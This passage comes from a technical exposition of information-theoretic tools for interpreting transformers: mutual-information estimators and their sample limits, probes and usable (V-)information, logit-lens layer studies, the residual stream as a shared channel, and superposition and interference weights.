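I(X;Y) ≥ E_real[f(X,Y)] − ln E_mismatched[exp f(X,Y)]

where the mismatched pairs combine the x of one prompt with the y of another. The two sides are equal if f is the logarithm of how much likelier a pair is among the real ones than among the mismatched ones. MINE (Mutual Information Neural Estimator), which Belghazi and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a neural network for f and trains it to make the right-hand side as large as possible.

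The average of an exponential is the weak point because very rare events can dominate it, as McAllester and Stratos (2018) point out in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*. Suppose f is 20 on all real pairs and on one mismatched pair in 10,000, and 0 on all other mismatched pairs. The exact right-hand side is 20 − 10.8 = 9.2 nats. But a sample of 10,000 mismatched pairs has a 37 percent chance of containing none of the rare ones, and then the estimate is 20 nats. Belghazi and colleagues had published a theorem that a moderate number of samples is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof.

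For a related reason, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) warn in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* that MINE's estimates from a finite sample are neither upper nor lower bounds.

InfoNCE, from van den Oord and colleagues (2018), avoids the unstable term by turning the problem into a multiple-choice test. For each x, the critic has to pick the true y out of K candidates, of which K − 1 come from other prompts:

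I(X;Y) ≥ E[ log ( exp f(x,y) / ((1/K) Σⱼ exp f(x,yⱼ)) ) ]

The sum includes the true y, so the fraction can never exceed K, nor the estimate log K. Poole and colleagues describe this estimator as having low variance but high bias, and estimators without the cap as having low bias but high variance.

A common assumption is that InfoNCE is accurate as long as log K is above the true value. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, proved a tighter ceiling. If the true value is I bits, even a perfect critic gives at most

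I − log₂( 1 + (2^I − 1)/K )

When the true information is I = 2 bits and the test has K = 4 candidates, log₂ K is also 2, but the ceiling on the estimate is 1.19 bits. With K = 64, the ceiling rises to 1.93 bits. For a true value of 10 bits, 64 candidates give at most 5.9 bits and 1,024 give at most 9.0. To reduce this bias, Ryu and colleagues also propose adding a "none of these" option to the test. The critic then learns the actual ratio of probabilities instead of a multiple of it. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over real pairs gives an estimate with much less bias, but the estimate is no longer a guaranteed lower bound.

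Dimension affects both methods through the critic. A critic with thousands of inputs can memorise which training pairs belong together, and the estimate on those pairs then has little to do with the dependence between the variables. Evaluating on fresh pairs removes this error, but the critic may still miss a real relationship, which makes the estimate too low by an unknown amount.

### What N samples can certify

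The ceilings near log N are not a peculiarity of these methods. McAllester and Stratos considered every possible procedure that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on the mutual information. They required the bound to hold with at least 99 percent probability whatever the distribution. Their theorem says that for N ≥ 50, with at least 96 percent probability, such a procedure returns no more than

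2 ln N + 5 nats

For 10,000 samples, that is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion samples. The limit is ln N nats in a related setting, where the procedure is given the exact joint distribution but has only samples of mismatched pairs.

The proof is a version of the birthday paradox. It starts with a variable that has an enormous number of rare values and replaces the tail of its distribution with roughly a constant times N² equally likely values, where N is the sample size. Values from the tail almost never repeat in a sample under either distribution, so nobody can tell from the sample which one produced it. The altered variable has an entropy of only about 2 ln N nats, and mutual information cannot exceed entropy. A procedure that is correct for the altered variable must therefore also give a low estimate for the original.

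We can get around the theorem either by assuming something about the distribution, as the Gaussian formula does, or by giving up the guarantee. McAllester and Stratos suggest the second approach. They train one model to predict X and another to predict X from Y, then subtract the second model's loss from the first's. The result is neither an upper nor a lower bound, but it beat the lower-bound methods in their synthetic experiments.

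Most questions about components involve too little information to reach this limit. The order of two names, for example, carries at most one bit, far below any of these ceilings. Estimating that information is still difficult because the activation has many dimensions.

### Checking an estimate

The simplest check is to shuffle the targets so that each activation is paired with another prompt's target. The true mutual information is then zero, so whatever the estimator returns is bias. In the 64-dimensional Gaussian example, shuffling gives the same 0.3 bits as the original data, so the estimate is no evidence of dependence. An estimator can return about zero on shuffled data and still be far too low on real data, as can happen with estimators that level off at log N.

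Butakov and colleagues use artificial data to check whether an estimate is too low. They draw correlated Gaussian vectors with a chosen mutual information and pass each through a smooth, invertible map. The maps change the vectors' shape and dimension but not their mutual information, so the estimator should return the chosen value.

Changing the sample size helps reveal both kinds of error. The Gaussian bias is proportional to 1/N, so an estimate of 1.3 bits from 10,000 prompts that falls to 1.15 with 20,000 and 1.075 with 40,000 is converging to 1 bit. If an estimate converges to zero in this way, it is entirely bias. If it rises by about one bit each time N doubles (or K, for InfoNCE), it is probably at its ceiling.

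To estimate how much of the result is due to training, researchers can repeat the measurement on an untrained model of the same architecture and take the difference. A transformer with random weights still carries each token's embedding along the residual stream, so information about the current word is available at many layers even before training.

### A probe gives a lower bound

For a target with a few possible values, interpretability researchers mostly train a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts the target Y from an activation T. If q(y|t) is the probability that the probe assigns to y on seeing t, then

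I(Y;T) ≥ H(Y) − E[−log₂ q(Y|T)]

The last term is the probe's average loss in bits, or cross-entropy. It exceeds H(Y|T) by the average KL divergence between the true probabilities and the probe's. KL divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative. Poole and colleagues attribute the bound to Barber and Agakov. Computing the bound requires H(Y), the entropy of the target, which is easy to find for something like the first name in a prompt. If H(Y) is unknown, we can still compare two activations by their probes' losses, because H(Y) cancels.

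Suppose Mary and John come first equally often, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. A probe that is right 90 percent of the time and always assigns 0.9 to its choice has a loss of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is at least 0.53 bits. If the probe is equally accurate but assigns 0.99 to its choice, the loss is 0.68 bits and the bound falls to 0.32. At 0.999, the bound is almost zero. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, so the bound has to be calculated from the probe's probabilities, and overconfidence makes it too low.

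The loss has to come from prompts that the probe did not train on. A linear probe on 768 coordinates can usually fit any labelling of 500 prompts perfectly. Even if the labels were random, its training loss would then suggest that the activations carry a full bit of information about them.

When the target Y depends only on the prompt, the injectivity results imply that the exact mutual information between Y and the last-token state is H(Y), so we knew it was 1 bit before training any probe. If the bound from a probe reaches only 0.3 bits, the other 0.7 bits are still in the state, but this kind of probe, trained on this much data, could not extract them.

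### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made that limitation part of the definition. Instead of approximating what an ideal observer could learn, they fix a family V of allowed readers and ask how much the best reader in the family gains from seeing the activation. Each reader f turns an activation t into a probability distribution f[t] over the target, and it also gives a distribution f[∅] for when it sees nothing. The usable information, or V-information, is

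I_V(T → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T)

H_V(Y) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](Y)]

H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f[T](Y)]

(Strictly, each minimum is an infimum, which readers in the family may approach without reaching.) If a reader in the family can output some distribution, the family must also contain a reader that ignores its input and always outputs that distribution. This ensures that usable information is never negative, and it is zero if T and Y are independent.

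If V contains every possible function, the definition gives Shannon's mutual information. If V contains linear functions that predict the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance, it gives the R² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the target. Unlike mutual information, V-information can change when T and Y are swapped, because a reader may find it easy to compute Y from T but practically impossible to compute T from Y, as with the one-way functions used in cryptography.

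The same quantity has a pointwise version, which applies to a single prompt. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, restate it as the log probability that the best reader with the input gives the right answer, minus the log probability that the best reader without the input does. In the example of the two names, a probability of 0.9 for the correct name gives +0.85 bits, and a probability of 0.1 gives −2.32 bits. If nine prompts have probability 0.9 for every one that has 0.1, the average is 0.53 bits, as before. A single prompt can therefore have a negative value even when the average is positive.

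Usable information also has a conditional version, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes as the usable information in one variable about a target beyond what a second variable provides. It could measure how much a head's output adds for a linear reader that already sees the token embedding.

Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove that the error from N samples shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N for typical families of readers, with a constant that depends on the family's complexity. For a linear reader with bounded weights, and inputs and targets of length at most 1, their formula guarantees an error below about 0.3 nats from 10,000 samples, with 90 percent probability. This guarantee is loose, but it contains no term that grows exponentially with dimension. It assumes that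 the best reader in the family has been found. Frey and Ethayarajh note that nobody can verify this when the readers are large neural networks. In practice, researchers use the reader that training produced in place of the best one.

### How computation makes information usable

By the data processing inequality, no function of T can have more mutual information with Y than T has. However, applying a function to T can increase the usable information about Y. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message whose public key is known. With unlimited computation, anyone could work out the plain text, so the encrypted and decrypted messages have the same mutual information with any topic we might want to predict. But ordinary language-processing models can use only the decrypted message to predict it.

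Xu and colleagues call this a violation of the inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) more carefully describes the processing as making existing information more usable without creating any new information. The inequality still holds for Shannon information, but it doesn't apply to the information a limited reader can use.

Whether a processing step g can increase the usable information in T depends on f, the best reader of g(T). If the combination f(g(T)) is itself a reader in V, someone who has only T can apply it, so T was already at least as usable as g(T). If the combination isn't in V, g may have done something that no reader in V can do. For example, a linear map followed by a linear reader is still a linear reader, so the output matrix of an attention head cannot increase what a linear reader can extract from the head's averaged values. The nonlinear function in an MLP can increase what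 a linear reader can extract from the function's input.

XOR, the function that compares two bits, is the smallest example. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1, and let Y be their product, so that Y is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The reader is a logistic regression, which gives Y = +1 the probability

σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Reversing the signs of both inputs leaves Y unchanged, so the weights (w₁, w₂) and (−w₁, −w₂) have the same average loss. The loss is a convex function of the weights, so the loss at the midpoint between two settings is never higher than the average of their losses. Here the midpoint is w₁ = w₂ = 0, so the best linear reader ignores its input and assigns probability ½ to each answer. Its loss is 1 bit, which equals the entropy of Y, so the usable information is 0 bits.

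Now let an MLP compute |x₁ + x₂| − 1, which takes two ReLU neurons and a constant. This is +1 if the inputs agree and −1 if they differ, so it is their product. A linear reader that gives this number a weight of 5 has a loss of only 0.01 bits, and larger weights bring the loss as close to zero as we like. The usable information has risen from 0 bits to 1. The Shannon information about Y was 1 bit before the MLP and is 1 bit after it. (Neither input alone carries any of that bit, which also makes XOR the standard case of synergy.)

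The example also shows that one has to specify the family of readers exactly. Many people would use "linear probe" both for the readers considered so far and for readers that apply a linear threshold and then assign any probabilities they like to the two sides. A linear threshold can separate the case where both inputs are +1 from the other three. A reader of the second kind is then certain of Y in that case and assigns probability 1/3 to Y = +1 in the other three, which gives 0.31 bits from the original inputs.

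### Measurements by layer in language models

Several recent studies apply these ideas to language models without training a probe. They use the model's own unembedding matrix as the reader and apply it to the residual stream after an earlier layer. Interpretability researchers call this the logit lens.

Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Contextual Knowledge in LLMs through V-usable Information based Layer Enhancement*, measured information about an answer contained in the prompt by tracking the logit lens's loss on that answer. They used CounterFact, a dataset in which the context can contradict what the model learned in training. The Llama models generally had more usable information in intermediate layers than in the last one. Across the models, usable information typically rose over a range of layers and then levelled off or fell.

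To see how much this matters for answers, they compared the ordinary model with one that stops at its best-performing earlier layer and answers from there. The scores, as percentages, were:

| Model | Examples | Final layer | Best earlier layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | all | 54.32 | 70.76 |
| Llama2-7B | context inconsistent with the model's knowledge | 42.53 | 66.47 |
| Llama2-7B | context consistent with it | 90.90 | 86.86 |
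| Llama3.1-8B | all | 57.72 | 67.52 |
| Llama3.1-8B | context inconsistent with the model's knowledge | 45.98 | 59.97 |
| Llama3.1-8B | context consistent with it | 90.05 | 86.41 |

Stopping early helps only on examples where the context and the model's knowledge disagree, and it does some harm where they agree. So the late layers do more than lose the answer from the context. They plausibly shift probability toward what the model learned in training, which hurts when the context contradicts it and helps otherwise.

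In early layers, a low value from the logit lens is weaker evidence that the information is absent than it is in late layers. The unembedding was trained to decode the final layer, so if an early layer represents the answer along other directions, the logit lens misses it, while a trained probe might not. This mismatch is a weaker explanation near the end of the model, where applying the unembedding is close to what the model does to produce its actual output. The late decline is therefore better evidence about the model than the early rise is. Xu and colleagues define usable information by minimising loss over a family of readers, but the logit lens is a single fixed reader, so the result is strictly that reader's performance rather than usable information in their sense.

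Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, use the same reader with a different target. They sample answers from a model and compute the average loss per token of each answer at every layer, once with the question in the prompt and once without it:

I_ℓ(x → y) = H_ℓ(y|∅) − H_ℓ(y|x)

Here ℓ is the layer, x the question and y the sampled answer. If a token of the answer has a surprisal of 6 bits at some layer without the question and 2 bits with it, the question provides 4 bits per token at that layer. The method adds the values over all layers and uses the total, together with how often the model repeats an answer, to decide which answers to trust. In tests on five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters and four question-answering benchmarks, it gave a better balance of reliability and small answer sets than scores based on the output text. The advantage was clearest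 when the test questions came from a different subject than the calibration questions.

That result is about prediction, and the total over layers does not measure the information in the model. The residual stream carries most of its content from one layer to the next, so a sum over 30 layers can count the same bits 30 times. The target is also the model's own answer, right or wrong, so a high value indicates that the question shaped the answer but doesn't show whether the answer is true.

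*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) moves further from mutual information by recording the entropy of the logit lens's predictions at every layer, without using a target. In GPT models this entropy starts high and declines gradually. In Gemma models it starts low, rises in the middle layers and falls again near the end, and Llama models follow a similar course with a steeper rise. A simple classifier could tell from these curves whether a model was continuing a story, counting its words or extracting its subject or moral. On 2,400 prompts per model, it scored between 94.8 and 98.4 on ROC-AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. However, low entropy only means that the readout is confident. A layer that confidently predicts the wrong word has low entropy and may provide no usable information about the right one.

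### Does the number describe the probe or the model?

In the XOR example, a linear reader gets 0 bits and a reader with two hidden neurons gets 1 bit from the same activations. It seems fair to object that the second number reflects the reader's computation. A powerful enough probe could itself work out a sentence's grammar from the raw token embeddings, and its success could be mistaken for evidence that the model's first layer encodes grammar.

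One reply is to measure how much a probe can do without help from the model's representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks, in which a probe must predict an arbitrary label assigned to each word in the vocabulary. Because the labels are arbitrary, the probe can only succeed by memorising them. If it does about as well on these labels as on parts of speech, its success with parts of speech is weak evidence about the model. A control task only detects memorisation, so it may miss a probe that computes a regular function the model never computes, such as the product of two coordinates.

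Description length takes into account how hard it is to learn the probe. Voita and Titov (2020) asked how many bits it would take to send all the labels to a receiver who already had the activations. In one version, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next batch. Suppose there are 1,000 binary labels, and a probe trained on either of two layers eventually needs 0.1 bits per label. If it reaches that rate after 50 labels on the first layer and 500 on the second, and learns nothing useful before then, the totals are about 145 and 550 bits. Both layers have 0.9 bits of usable information per label for a fully trained probe, but learning to extract it is much easier from the first layer. The result still depends on the type of probe and the order of the labels, but an elaborate probe that needs many examples no longer scores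 as well as a simple one.

A third approach is to choose a reader that resembles the component that reads the activation inside the model. For example, a linear probe can be given only the projection of the residual stream that a head in the next layer reads, which limits it to information that head could receive. The logit lens suits the last layer, where the model itself applies the unembedding, but is an arbitrary choice for the fifth. The match is never complete, since a head multiplies queries by keys and an MLP applies its own nonlinear function. Even if a reader resembling a component can extract information, the component may not use it.

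We think the objection is right about claims like "this layer contains 0.9 bits about grammar", which don't specify the reader, but has less force against claims that do. Xu and colleagues regard the explicit family of readers as an advantage of their definition. Choosing a family is much like choosing a prompt distribution, in that the number depends on the choice but comparisons are sound while it stays fixed. With the same family, target and prompts, we can compare two layers, or a trained and an untrained model. If a linear reader can extract 0 bits before an MLP and 1 bit after it, the difference comes from the MLP, because the reader was the same both times.

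## The residual stream as a shared channel with limited capacity

Every head and MLP layer adds its output to the same vector, so a later component that reads one output also picks up part of the others. The Gaussian multiple-access channel models this situation, in which several signals add together before reaching a receiver, as when many phones transmit to one mast. The model gives rates in bits, which a count of dimensions and neurons does not, but it relies on conditions that a transformer mostly doesn't meet.

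### One sender and two

With a single sender, the received number is Y = X + Z, where X is the transmitted number and Z is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ². The signal needs a limit on its strength, because otherwise the sender could space its values so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter. The usual limit is on the power P, the average of X². Shannon's formula for the capacity is then

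C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²)

A signal power of 15 and a noise variance of 1 give a capacity of ½ log₂(1 + 15) = 2 bits per use. Roughly speaking, the received values spread four times as widely as the noise, so about four levels can be distinguished.

Now add a second sender, so that Y = X₁ + X₂ + Z. Ahlswede and Liao worked out in the early 1970s which pairs of rates R₁ and R₂ such a channel allows. In the Gaussian case the limits are

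R₁ ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P₁/σ²)

R₂ ≤ ½ log₂(1 + P₂/σ²)

R₁ + R₂ ≤ ½ log₂(1 + (P₁ + P₂)/σ²)

If both senders have power 15, either can send 2 bits when the other is silent, but together they can send only ½ log₂ 31 ≈ 2.48 bits. The receiver can reach this total by first decoding the second sender's signal while treating the first sender's as extra noise, which allows ½ log₂(1 + 15/16) ≈ 0.48 bits. It then subtracts the second signal and decodes the first at the full 2 bits.

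More senders add little. With 144 of them, the number of heads in GPT-2 small, the total is 5.5 bits, or 0.04 bits each. More dimensions help much more. Suppose the channel has two dimensions, with noise of variance 1 in each, and each sender transmits along a fixed direction. If c is the cosine of the angle between the directions, the largest total is

½ log₂((1 + P)² − P²c²)

For P = 15, this is 4 bits when the directions are perpendicular and 2.48 bits when they coincide. At an angle of 60 degrees it is still 3.8 bits, so an ideal receiver loses little information when the directions overlap moderately.

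### The assumptions in a transformer

The limit on the total rate assumes independent senders, but a transformer's components all compute their outputs from the same stream. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) reports that three quarters of what a layer adds to the stream is a fixed linear map of the vector it received. Dependence can raise or lower the total rate. If both senders transmit the same signal, the amplitudes add, the combined power is 60 instead of 30, and the channel can carry 2.97 bits. If one transmits the negative of the other, they cancel and no signal arrives. Cancellation is common in practice. Across 18 language models, Oskin found that contributions against the predicted token add up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour.

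An ordinary forward pass has no noise, so the noise has to come from outside. If an analyst adds noise of variance σ², each fourfold reduction in σ² raises the capacity by about one bit per dimension. Rounding errors could serve as the noise instead, but they set only a loose limit on capacity. For a signal of power 15, rounding in steps of 0.01 acts roughly like noise that allows 10 bits per dimension, or about 8,000 bits across the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small.

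Shannon's coding theorem relies on long blocks, whereas a component writes one vector at each position. The closest thing to a block is the width of the stream, since a component can spread a message over hundreds of dimensions. But there is no reason to expect the component's possible outputs to be as hard to confuse with one another as the codewords in the theorem.

Finally, the receiver must have both senders' codebooks and decode the signals jointly or one after the other. A later head reads the stream through fixed linear maps and can't decode one message and then subtract it. A receiver that treats the other signal as noise gets 0.48 bits from each sender, for a total of 0.95 instead of the 2.48 possible when it decodes both. A transformer also has many receivers that use different information. Information theorists call this an interference channel, and its exact limits are unknown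 in general, even for two senders and two receivers. The formulas therefore help explain how sharing works but don't give a capacity for GPT-2.

### Interference in place of noise

When a component misreads the stream, the cause is usually the stream's other contents. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey, describe this with features, which are properties of the input such as "written in French". Feature i has a value fᵢ and a direction wᵢ, and the stream is the sum of all the fᵢwᵢ plus a residual ξ for everything the features leave out. A reader that projects onto a direction vᵢ gets

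vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ + vᵢ·ξ

The sum over the other features is the interference. It takes the place of the noise Z in the Gaussian channel. Like Z, it has a mean and a variance, in this case taken over a distribution of prompts.

Interference between features is fixed by the prompt, unlike the random noise in a Gaussian channel. Suppose the vector used to read "written in French" has an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "about cooking", and a prompt has cooking at strength 5. The reading is then off by 0.5 every time the prompt is run, so averaging over repetitions, the standard remedy for noise, does not help. But a component that can also read the cooking feature can subtract the error exactly. The error may also depend on the signal, which the Gaussian model rules out. This happens, for instance, if French texts in the prompt distribution are about cooking more often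 than other texts are.

Some interference is unavoidable when features outnumber dimensions. For M directions of length 1 in d dimensions,

Σᵢ≠ⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)² ≥ M(M − d)/d

The bound follows from the matrix of dot products wᵢ·wⱼ. Its diagonal consists of M ones, so its eigenvalues add up to M, and at most d of them are nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared dot products. This sum is at least M²/d, the value it takes when the d eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting the M ones on the diagonal gives the bound.

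With 10,000 features in 768 dimensions, the typical overlap between two feature directions is at least 0.035. Random directions give 0.036, so training can barely reduce the typical overlap, though it can affect which pairs overlap. If 20 features are active at strength 1 with unrelated signs, the interference in a reading is about 0.15. With 800 active, the interference is as large as the signal. Superposition, which stores more features than there are dimensions by using overlapping directions, therefore depends on sparsity, where few features are active at once.

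The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Let each feature independently be 1 with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, and store h = f₁ − f₂. A ReLU applied to h reads the first feature, and a ReLU applied to −h reads the second. Both readings are right unless both features are active, which happens on average once in 400 prompts. The two features have a joint entropy of 0.573 bits, and h retains 0.548 bits, or 96 percent. But Shi and colleagues show that even the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, no matter how rare the features are.

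Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, show where the method fails. Each pair has a dot product of −½. If only one feature is active, the readings for the other two are negative and a ReLU sets them to zero, so the recovery is exact. If all three are active with equal strength, their vectors sum to zero, the same result as when no feature is active, so no reader can tell the two cases apart.

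The width a layer needs also depends on how later components read it. Shi and colleagues contrast two results for k features active at once. Garg and colleagues (2026) proved that the width must grow almost as fast as k² if one linear map has to read every possible combination. Sparse optimisation, which searches for a small set of features that accounts for the vector, needs a width proportional to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A head or an MLP neuron starts with a linear projection and runs no such search, so the k² result is probably closer to a transformer's situation.

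### Counting effective features

In a trained model nobody has a list of the features. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, get one from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of learned directions. They add up how strongly each entry is active over many samples and divide by the total, which gives entry i a share pᵢ. With the entropy H(p) in nats, the number of effective features is

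F = exp(H(p))

Superposition can be measured as F/n, where F is the effective number of features and n is the number of neurons in the layer. Four features with shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have an entropy of 1.75 bits, like the four letters in the first section, so F = 2^1.75 ≈ 3.36. In a layer of two neurons, that is 1.68 effective features per neuron. Four equal shares would give F = 4. A dictionary with a thousand entries in use can have an F of 50 if most of them are rarely active.

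Shannon's source coding theorem sets a minimum average code length, which is 1.75 binary digits per letter for the four letters. Bereska and colleagues use the theorem to go from entropy to neurons, saying that it makes F the smallest number of neurons that can encode the features without interference. But the exponential of the entropy is the number of equally likely letters that would have the same entropy. It doesn't limit the number of neurons, since one neuron with four distinguishable output levels could transmit any of the four letters.

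Several features can be active together, so their shares are not the probabilities of alternative letters either. Four features with equal shares give an F of 4, but the number of bits they carry depends on when they are active. They carry 0 bits if all four are always on at a fixed strength, 2 bits if exactly one is on at a time, each equally often, and 4 bits if each is on half the time independently of the others.

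F can also be too high or too low as an estimate of the minimum number of neurons. Three equally common features that are active one at a time have F = 3, but the 120-degree arrangement stores them in two dimensions and recovers them exactly. Four features with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 have F = 2.56, which suggests that three neurons are enough, but if the features vary independently, they need four perpendicular directions to avoid interfering with one another.

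F makes more sense as an index of diversity. Ecologists use the same formula for the effective number of species in a habitat, as Bereska and colleagues point out, and they too recommend it for comparing networks measured in the same way rather than as a literal count. The shares also ignore correlations between features, so two dictionary entries that split one feature between them count as two. (Whether separate components carry the same information is a question of redundancy.)

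The validation used 100 toy networks that represent 20 known features with 5 neurons, with sparsity ranging from almost none to almost complete. Bereska and colleagues computed reference values of F/n from the networks' weights, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and calculated F/n from the autoencoders alone. The two sets of values correlated at 0.94. This is good evidence that the autoencoder step works when the features are simple and known. The comparison does not test whether F is the number of neurons required, because the reference values come from weights that already represent the features in superposition.

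Some indirect evidence bears on that claim. Bereska and colleagues took small transformers that reverse or sort a short sequence and forced their activations into fewer and fewer dimensions. F/n rose from about 0.3 to 1, but further compression made performance collapse without raising F/n. The networks had about 12 effective features for reversing and 10 for sorting. The researchers suggest that these tasks don't permit superposition because the features are active on nearly every input. In that case each feature needs its own dimension, and F is close to the number of features if their shares are similar. The experiment therefore covers the case in which the neuron reading is most plausible.

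The autoencoder's settings also affect F. In a test with 64 hidden neurons, F levelled off as the dictionary grew from half to 16 times the number of neurons, as long as the penalty on activity was strong enough. With a weak penalty, F kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into finer ones. The largest model in the study was Pythia-70M, with 70 million parameters. Bereska and colleagues found the most effective features in its MLP layers and the fewest in attention, with a peak in an early MLP layer. The paper gives two different figures for that layer, 5,600 effective features and 10,000 (20 times the number of neurons), so the ranking of layers is more credible than either figure.

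### The communication map

In the formula for a reading, the interference depends on the dot products between the directions one component reads and the directions other components write. Wang's map of GPT-2 small and six other models, described in the first section, uses these dot products. The squared score of a pair of components is a weighted average of the squared cosines between its read and write directions, with more weight on the directions the two components use most strongly.

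Depending on the model, 70 to 89 percent of head pairs had an overlap more than two standard deviations from that expected for random orientations, averaged over the three ways a later head can use an earlier one's output (in its queries, keys or values). In GPT-2 small, 55 percent of pairs overlapped more than chance for keys and 34 percent overlapped less. For values, 25 percent overlapped more than chance and 65 percent less. In untrained models, only 2 to 3 percent of pairs were beyond two standard deviations on either side. During the training of two Pythia models, the unusually large overlaps appeared within the first thousand steps, and the unusually small ones appeared only after that.

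A small overlap between two heads keeps one head's output out of the other's input, much as separate frequency bands keep radio stations from interfering with each other. These pairs appear late in training, which would make sense if training first builds useful connections and then reduces interference, but Wang leaves the cause open. When the overlap is large, one can't tell from the weights alone whether it is a useful connection or interference that training has not removed.

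Among GPT-2's neurons, Wang found 140,927 pairs whose write and read directions have a cosine of at least 0.2 in absolute value, compared with about 14 expected by chance. On ordinary text, the activations of pairs above 0.5 had a median correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. Wang also grouped GPT-2's 144 heads by their strongest connections, without using any prompts. One group of 30 contained all five induction heads, which copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Replacing the whole group's outputs with averages removed 94.7 percent of the model's gain from seeing a random sequence a second time. Replacing the outputs of the five induction heads alone removed 60.8 percent, and matched random groups removed 1.9 percent. The grouping therefore located heads that matter for this behaviour.

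A second experiment removed only two directions from the stream, chosen for their strong connections to many components and to position information. This destroyed 82 to 96 percent of the same gain in six models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In the three Pythia models, however, the loss on ordinary text also rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of only 10.8 nats, so the removal damaged these models too broadly to show that the two directions are a dedicated channel for copying. The evidence for such a channel is better in GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6 nats.

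### How many dimensions are in use

Oskin trained a model of GPT-2 small's size and reports that it uses about a quarter of the stream's width, the same quarter at every depth, which would be about 190 of the 768 dimensions. For the model's first five layers, Oskin also reports a participation ratio of 98 to 107, depending on the random seed. A participation ratio is an effective count like F, but it gives more weight to the largest shares. It is usually computed as 1/Σpᵢ², where pᵢ is direction i's share of the variance. Shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 have a participation ratio of 2.9 and an F of 3.36. Two reasonable ways of counting the dimensions in use can therefore give quite different numbers.

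If most of the width is free, a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain why features overlap. Oskin has some direct evidence of free space. A random direction can carry a signal between two components installed in different layers, with no other component set up to read it. But a feature that is active once in 100,000 tokens adds almost nothing to the variance, so a direction can look empty and still hold many rare features. These figures also come from a single small architecture.

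### Interference weights

Overlapping features also affect how we interpret a model's weights. The effective weight from one feature to another, or to a token's output score, is the dot product of the direction the first writes and the direction the second reads. When these directions share a few hundred dimensions, most pairs get a nonzero weight whether or not the connection is useful. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the useless or harmful ones interference weights. They put 100 features into 20 dimensions and trained the same toy network from two random seeds. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights, though fixed within each network, were unrelated between the two. They describe the note as preliminary and ask readers to place low confidence in it.

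*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) follows this up in a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters. Writing out the weight for every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs gives about 331 million weights. The paper scores each one by how much it changes the model's output and by whether removing it raises or lowers the loss.

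For example, the largest direct weight from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. That continuation never occurs in the training data, so any effect the weight has is harmful. Its effect is only about a thousandth of that of the weights from "IN" with the most effect, because other parts of the model outweigh it. A weight's size is therefore a poor guide to its importance. Removing the 70 percent of weights with the least effect raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85 percent raised it by 0.1.

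That leaves roughly 50 million weights, about 17 times the model's parameter count. So interference accounts for a large part of the expanded model, but a great many useful connections still share the stream, at least with this choice of features.

### Storing features and computing with them

If a layer stores "written in French" and "is a question", some neurons must still compute the feature "is a question in French", and computing features takes much more width than storing them. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) gives bounds on how many neurons a network needs to compute M features, each the AND of two on-off inputs, when both inputs and outputs are in superposition. A number of neurons proportional to log M can be enough to store the features, as long as few are active at once, but computing them takes at least on the order of √(M log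 M) neurons. So n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n such features.

When the network must make no errors, the lower bound follows from a counting argument. One architecture has to be able to compute any list of M ANDs, in any order, depending on its weights. There are at least M! such lists, and each needs different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M. If the network has a fixed number of n × n matrices with a fixed number of bits per entry, n² must grow at least as fast as M log M.

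For a million ANDs, log₂(M!) is about 18.5 million bits. Storing that many bits in a single square matrix of 8-bit weights takes at least 1,520 neurons. Going from a million features to a trillion doubles log M but raises √(M log M) by a factor of about 1,400. Adler and Shavit extend the bound to networks that get some inputs wrong, and give a construction that uses on the order of √M · log M neurons, so the bound is nearly tight.

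The bound applies to an architecture that has to handle every list, and a smaller network can be enough for a fixed list. Shi and colleagues compare their result with the work of Hänni and colleagues (2024), who build one layer that makes the ANDs of all pairs of D inputs readable. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and is active only if at least two of those inputs are active. To read the AND of a pair, one averages the neurons connected to both inputs. There are about D²/2 pairs, but if the inputs are in superposition, the required width grows only like √D, up to logarithmic factors. This doesn't contradict the lower bound, because the weights don't have to specify which ANDs to compute.

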